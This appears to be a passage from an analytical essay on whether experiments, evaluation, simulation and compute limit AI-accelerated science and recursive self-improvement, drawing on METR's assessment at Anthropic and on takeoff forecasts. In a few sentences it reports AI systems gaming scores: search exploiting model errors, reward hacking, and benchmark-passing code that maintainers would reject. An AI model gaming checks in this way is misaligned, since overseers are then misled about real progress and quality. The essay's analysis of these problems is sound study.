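A self-driving laboratory uses software to choose experiments and robots to carry them out. The University of Toronto has 50, according to the Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report* (2026). The consortium says it is still in its building phase. It reports new particles for delivering drugs, catalysts for producing hydrogen, and a company that finds cooling fluids for data centres roughly 100 times faster than conventional methods.

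A speedup like this does not measure how many results hold up. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of such systems, recommends counting attempted actions, valid experiments and independently confirmed claims separately. A laboratory could double the number of samples it makes without confirming any more discoveries. The review also warns against using a single score to guide a laboratory, because a low score could mean either that the experiment was badly chosen or that the robots carried it out badly.

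Robots still can't do most experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automation mostly covers some chemistry and becomes much harder with animals. Agents may widen the range of experiments robots can do. In Bai, Zhao and colleagues' *Self-Building Labs*, agents developed the robot skills for making quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals, in 96 small wells. The researchers set the goals and approved the plans. Better software would not shorten the eight hours that the mixtures had to sit at 60 °C.

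Automated synthesis has not considerably changed the overall rate at which scientists discover and make materials so far, according to *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026). Predicted materials outnumber synthesized ones by orders of magnitude.

### Can simulation replace the experiment?

If a computer could accurately predict the outcome of an experiment, it could check thousands of candidates a day with little need for a laboratory. Bisht and colleagues propose using simulators of molecules and mechanical systems as verifiers when training AI scientists. Agents can already run some of these simulations from start to finish, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026).

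For materials, the usual simulation is density functional theory, which estimates a crystal's energy from quantum mechanics. A compound should be stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy. Three large databases each list on the order of 100,000 compounds that pass this test, but few people had checked how many of them actually form.

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, chose 34 compounds listed as stable or nearly so, and tried to make each by melting its ingredients together with an electric arc:

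| Outcome | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Formed an ordered structure that a database had predicted to be stable | 6 |
| Formed a different ordered structure | 2 |
| Formed a solid with elements mixed at random on some sites | 11 |
| Separated into several substances | 11 |
| Structure unresolved | 4 |

Only three of the first six compounds were clearly new. Other scientists had already made two, and the sixth closely resembled a known one. The team had screened out compounds that the databases marked as known, but it found some of the earlier reports only in a later search. A-Lab's critics had complained of the same problem.

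The simulations also sometimes give conflicting results. One database put a compound of titanium, platinum and silicon 4.8 units below the energy threshold for stability, but another put it 90.4 units above, and the compound did not form.

The method may have caused some of the failures, since a compound that doesn't form in an arc melter might form under gentler conditions. Success also varies with the chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds within one well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of its 15 predicted compounds in less familiar systems.

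Simulation is much more useful as a filter. Suppose 1% of candidates would work, and a simulation passes 80% of the good ones and 5% of the bad. Of 1,000 candidates, it passes eight good ones and about 50 bad ones. A laboratory then needs about seven experiments per success instead of 100. Di Gianluca and colleagues found such a filter, a model that estimates the risk of disorder from the ingredients alone. It put the risk above 50% for nine of the ten compounds that formed a disordered version of the predicted structure, and at 20% or less for the three new compounds.

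Claude's protein designs had all passed computer screening based on decades of measured structures, but between 65% and 77% of them failed to bind, depending on the setup. A search that optimised harder against the same screening models might do worse by finding designs that exploit the models' errors, as AlphaEvolve exploited a faulty integral.

Building better filters requires data from more experiments, including failed ones, which scientists rarely publish. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose better conditions for making new crystals than experienced chemists did. Simulation can reduce the number of experiments per discovery, but its accuracy depends on experiments already run.

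### Teslo on trials and regulation

Simulation is least able to replace experiments in people, where scientists know least about how a new drug will behave. Teslo (2026) argues in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* that clinical trials and regulation will limit medicine more than ever as AI speeds up the earlier stages. Trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. If the earlier work takes four years, doing it instantly would cut the total from 11 years to seven.

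Teslo's main evidence is that the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research fell for decades while scientific tools improved enormously. Teslo also describes a baby treated with a gene-editing therapy made for that one child. The scientists know how to do the same for other children, but manufacturing costs, which regulation helps drive up, make that hard.

Slow clinical trials partly support the claim about scarce inputs, because they limit how quickly researchers can check whether a drug works. But each new drug needs new patients, so a trial is not a harness that people can build once and run cheaply. Manufacturing rules are another obstacle that better problems and harnesses would not remove. Anthropic agrees, writing that much of the effort to speed up drug development concerns policy and operations more than scientific capability.

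AI could still help by sending better drugs into the same trials. Raising the success rate from one drug in ten to two in ten would double the number of approvals. Teslo notes that the long decline seems to have eased in the past decade, partly because genetics has made early tests better at predicting what will work in patients. These tests are an improved evaluation harness, but companies also moved towards cancer and rare diseases, where approval is often easier, so it is hard to say how much the tests contributed.

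### Kepler and the theory that scored worse

In the March interview with Patel, Tao described a case where the available check favoured the wrong theory. Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the planets move around the Sun in circles. Tao says this predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, which astronomers had been adjusting for more than a thousand years. Historians often consider the two closer in accuracy, but even a tie would have given a scorer no reason to prefer Copernicus. The Sun-centred theory became clearly more accurate only after Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses in 1609.

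Good data were essential to Kepler's success. He first believed that the five regular solids, such as the cube, fitted between the orbits of the six known planets. Tycho Brahe's observations, ten times more precise than any before, showed that this was wrong by about 10% and led Kepler to elliptical orbits. Brahe had in effect spent decades building a harness. But Kepler also had to spend years on a Sun-centred theory that did not yet score better.

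The history of astronomy also shows that giving a theory extra credit for being simple can mislead. A rule associated with the astronomer Johann Bode gives most planets' distances from the Sun as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, in units of the Earth's distance. It predicted an object at 2.8, where astronomers later found Ceres, and put the next planet beyond Saturn at 19.6, close to the 19.2 later measured for Uranus. The next value is 38.8, but Neptune is at 30.1. Tao calls the rule a numerical fluke, even though it was simple and had passed two real tests.

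In 1982, the materials scientist Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory ruled out for crystals. The field at first rejected the evidence, and other scientists were hostile for years. Shechtman received a Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation. Bisht and colleagues think a model trained on the literature of the time would probably have discarded the pattern. Software that identifies samples by comparing them to known structures would have found no match.

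The value of a new theory, like that of a new concept such as entropy, depends partly on later work, so Tao thinks it may never be possible to train a model to recognise such ideas by scoring them. This is a serious objection for new theories, since a better harness might only have sped up the rejection of Copernicus's theory. It matters much less for a question such as whether a drug blocks scarring in liver cells, which an experiment can answer as soon as a laboratory has time to run it.

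## What the constraint does to forecasts of AI progress

Most AI research happens on computers, with no need for cell cultures or clinical trials, and agents already do a large part of the work. If better models speed up AI research, the next models will arrive sooner and speed it up further, a cycle called recursive self-improvement. Forecasters disagree about how strong this cycle is. Its strength depends largely on whether AI speeds up only the work that already has a way to score results, or also improves judgement about what to try.

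Suppose 60% of a project's time goes to work that a computer can score, such as writing code and making it run faster, and the other 40% goes to deciding what to test and what the results mean. If AI makes the scored work ten times as fast, the project takes 46% of the original time, a speedup of 2.2. Even if the scored work took no time, the speedup would be only 2.5. If AI also halves the time spent deciding what to test and interpreting results, the speedup is 3.8 and the maximum rises to 5.

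### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on staffing, training compute, AI use and benchmark scores. The scores included those of unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

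The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the data, and is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR offers two possible explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR thinks progress has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

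METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025. The 80% is a judgement, because nobody ran the same research programme without AI for comparison.

METR has run such comparisons on a smaller scale, with open-source developers. In early 2025, AI made their tasks take 19% longer. In a later experiment, some of the same developers were 18% faster with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR (2026) calls the later data very weak evidence, because selection effects may have hidden a larger speedup.

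In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa used a different method, starting from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) put that figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before and that the code is no wordier, which is doubtful given how repetitive AI-written proofs are. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

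Outsiders can't check much of METR's assessment because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that the redactions include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis would be the most direct evidence of which input is scarce at a leading AI company.

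Anthropic's own estimates were similar, though its public wording was more reserved. In a public report in August, the company described the speedup from AI as substantial but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the report's private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

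The finding also covers only well-specified tasks, where evaluation harnesses already exist. Progress on work that is harder to score may have sped up less, or not at all.

### Research taste in the AI Futures model

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

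In their model, research taste is a skill that improves along with AI in general. They measure it in standard deviations from the median human researcher, and it rises by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Someone three standard deviations above the median is better than all but about one researcher in 740. An AI that starts at the median would reach that level in a year at the 2025 pace, or in six months if progress is twice as fast. This is one reason METR's estimate shortened the forecast so much.

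The group inferred the current level of taste from the speed of progress, without testing it directly:

1. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, its own contribution is a speedup of about 1.7 or 1.8, depending on whether the causes multiply or add. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7.
2. They ran the model many times with different assumptions and kept the runs in which AI had sped up progress by about that much by November 2026.
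3. In the median remaining run, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September.

Before METR's assessment, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The filter therefore keeps only a small, unusual share of runs. The true settings may be among them, but a result so unlikely under the model could also mean that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues consider several ways it might be wrong but reach no firm conclusion. Even the best AI model scored well below the researchers on *TASTE*, which is also some reason to doubt that AI had reached the median by September.

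The group compared the result with simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping runs that match a 1.7× speedup | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

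The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the data behind these methods comes from Anthropic. The full model's date moves later if the runs must also match a speedup of only 1.2 in May.

The group's methods have changed during the year. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, relied on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI can do by how long they take a person. They moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, thought this method had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers. They preferred to extrapolate the speedup that AI gives software engineers, minus 1. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast, successive doublings of the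 extra 0.5 give speedups of 2, 3 and 5 times.

### A gain that shrinks on the way to being useful

In *AI Takeoff* (2026), Ron Bodkin built a variant of the AI Futures model with help from Claude Fable 5.2. The variant splits research taste into two abilities, transfer and validity, because researchers usually test an idea on a small model before paying for a full-size training run. Transfer is the share of a small-scale gain that remains at full scale. Validity is how well the score tracks what the researchers want, such as a model that is more useful at work.

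Suppose a new training method improves a small model's score by 10%. If transfer is 0.5, the full-size model's score improves by 5%. If validity is 0.4, the method is worth

10% × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2%

Perfect transfer would raise that to 4%, the most possible while validity stayed at 0.4. The gap between score and real value also grows as gains accumulate. After 20 such methods, the full-size model's score would be 2.7 times as high, but its real value would be only 1.5 times as high. Someone who watched only the scores would greatly overestimate progress.

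Bodkin expects AI to learn transfer much faster than validity, because a company can check transfer by training the larger model and reading the score. Somebody has to catch reward hacking or try the model on real work to learn that a score misses what matters. Bodkin therefore lets taste for transfer grow by three standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, as in the AI Futures model, but taste for validity by only half a standard deviation.

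With these rates, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks arrives in February 2029. If validity also grows by three standard deviations a year, six times the rate assumed above, the date moves 20 months earlier to June 2027, close to the AI Futures median of July 2027.

The precise months are not very reliable. The half-standard-deviation figure is an assumption about a quantity that is, by definition, hard to measure, and the model also holds the growth of computing power fixed at about 180% a year. METR's figures can't be used to distinguish the two versions, because a benchmark index measures the score before any loss from poor validity. The difference between the dates is more informative than either date. In this model, slow growth in validity delays a very rapid takeoff by less than two years but does not prevent it.

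### Patel on AI research and mathematics

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Earlier this year, Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel's view changed mainly because AI had solved well-defined problems in mathematics so quickly.

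Patel accepts that this has not made AI good at asking questions, and quotes Toby Ord, who finds "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. But AI has solved famous problems without that ability, and Patel thinks the ability matters less in machine learning. Mathematicians want new concepts and understanding, as the Fields medallists argued in their declaration. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model better, and they can find out by experiment. Working through thousands of plausible changes would therefore be far more valuable to them than working through minor conjectures is to mathematicians.

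Patel's example is the Transformer. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, says people could have invented it two years earlier, since many researchers had already recognised the value of attention, its central mechanism. If major advances come from combining known ideas, a persistent system that has read everything should find them.

Identifying the right combination afterwards is easier, however, than picking it out from thousands beforehand. In InnovationEval, agents had a score and a large budget but could not match a published training method, which suggests that good feedback is not yet enough.

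Patel also points to how much work the companies have handed over to AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 a day over the summer.

Arvind Narayanan, who worked on Kirgis and colleagues' study of open-ended research, warns against inferring faster progress from Anthropic's figure. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan expects people to give AI any work they can specify as a task and to keep the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks. That work includes choosing the tasks, so problem selection would remain a human bottleneck even if AI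 completed every task.

### Reed on where problems come from

Six months before Patel's essay, Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, had argued that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed warns readers to expect "bombastic claims", but the argument is careful:

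1. AI gets good at what it can practise, and practice needs problems with some sign of success or failure.
2. For most work, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing it. Code is an exception, because the text *is* the work.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples.
4. Simulation can't fill the gap, because an AI that doesn't understand a task can't tell whether it is improving at it. Some of the information doesn't exist until customers, voters or opponents react.
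5. AI companies must therefore get both problems and feedback from putting models to work in the world, which is slow and expensive.

Reed cites SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that its automatic graders accept, so even coding, which has unusually good checks, has a validity problem. Reed also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI, where one engineer spends about a week on each task to repair a single weakness in a leading model.

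This applies the claim about scarce inputs to the whole economy. Patel could still be right about AI research, which happens mostly in code and has scores for many of its results. But Reed disagrees with Patel's expectation that automated AI research will lead to expert-level AI in every field by 2030. Reed thinks a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers would have no way to tell which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most, and would end up optimising a benchmark that only appeared to measure how much each design would help.

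But AI companies already sell their models widely, so they can collect this information while they automate research. Reed's argument therefore supports a forecast of uneven progress, slow where feedback is slow, better than it supports one of slow progress overall. Patel accepts part of the argument in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), writing that current models' inability to learn on the job limits their productivity and that it is "totally wrong" to think they can already automate all white-collar work.

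### Naam, Erdil and the strength of the loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam doubts that the cycle of AI improving AI can sustain itself, even if AI does all the research. He estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong for that to happen. His reasons include diminishing returns to better models, ideas that get harder to find, and the exponential growth in resources required just to keep up the current pace. He also thinks real research is much harder than the benchmarks suggest.

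Suppose each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement *r* times as large. The total improvement is then 1 + *r* + *r*² + … times the original, which grows without limit if *r* is 1 or more. If *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, five to ten times too small for unlimited growth, the total is only 1.11 to 1.25 times the original.

Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment has since made it harder to argue that there is no acceleration, but it does not show that the loop sustains itself. AI could make research 1.7 times as fast and the speedup could then stay at that level, so progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating.

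*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the length of each development cycle rapidly approaches zero. If one generation of AI took 12 months to build, the next six, the next three and so on, infinitely many generations would fit into 24 months. If each generation also needed at least three months of testing in real use, at most eight would fit. Slow evaluation can therefore rule out the most extreme forecasts even if everything else is automated.

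In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, who took the other side, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil's earlier work suggests why the date is so late. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that forecasters should not only extend current trends but also ask what makes a task difficult for AI, including how much training data exists and how many resources it takes to get a signal of success. On this view, forecasters could infer little from mathematics and coding, where harnesses take few resources, about when AI will master work that lacks such harnesses. In the interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu compare AI to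 the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more powerful engines.

### Computing power for experiments

Other researchers expect a lack of computing power to limit progress more than a lack of judgement. Agents can propose an idea for training a model within minutes, but testing it may take thousands of GPU-hours.

Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and 2% of the ideas it tests work. It finds two improvements a month however many ideas its agents propose. It would find four if it had twice as many chips, or if it chose better ideas to test, so that 4% of them worked. Neither chips nor problem selection is then the binding constraint in the strict sense, since improving either raises output. Good problem selection is more valuable when experiments are expensive.

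The same reasoning helps explain why Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold speedup in progress much more significant than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If progress were proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power, and computing power stayed the same, labour would have to become 2.9 times as productive to speed up progress 1.7-fold.

METR's findings are evidence against the view that computing power was the only limit at Anthropic, because progress sped up by more than the growth in training compute can explain. But AI may have produced part of the extra progress by making better use of the chips. For example, Claude's 52-fold speedup of training code has much the same effect as buying more hardware for that job. Speeding up code is also easy to score, so this result provides little evidence about whether AI's judgement has improved.

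If the supply of chips grows more slowly, the forecasts will be too early. Joel Becker, of METR, has considered what would happen if growth in computing power halved around 2028 and AI capabilities slowed in proportion. Kokotajlo estimated in April that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every four months. At that rate, going from week-long to month-long tasks would take about eight months, compared with about 16 after such a slowdown.

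### What would separate these views

Repeating METR's measurement would be the most direct test of the feedback loop. If AI's contribution is still about 1.7 in mid-2027, Naam's view will look much better. A rise to 3 or more, without faster growth in computing power, would favour the AI Futures Project's view. Anthropic would have to give METR similar access again for the repeat, and outsiders would learn more if Anthropic allowed METR to publish the analysis of bottlenecks.

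Benchmark scores alone can't establish validity, but researchers could regularly ask maintainers what share of the code changes that pass automatic tests they would accept. If scores kept rising quickly but that share stayed near half, Bodkin's slower forecast would be more plausible. If the share rose towards 100% without people writing better tests, AI would be getting better at what the tests miss.

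To compare judgement with computing power, researchers could give one group of agents ten times the original budget of GPU-hours, and another group the original budget plus a short list of ideas chosen by experts. A bigger improvement in the group with more GPU-hours would suggest that computing power was scarcer than judgement. If neither group improved much, the agents' ability to carry out ideas would more likely be the limit, as it partly was in InnovationEval.

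A test of Reed's argument should use tasks that AI companies have not built training problems for. Erdil's prediction that AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, within a year could provide one. Many of those games are obscure, so a model that beat them without practising on each would have learned something that Reed thinks requires practice. Success would be much weaker evidence against Reed if companies had first turned thousands of the games into training tasks, because games come with their own scores.
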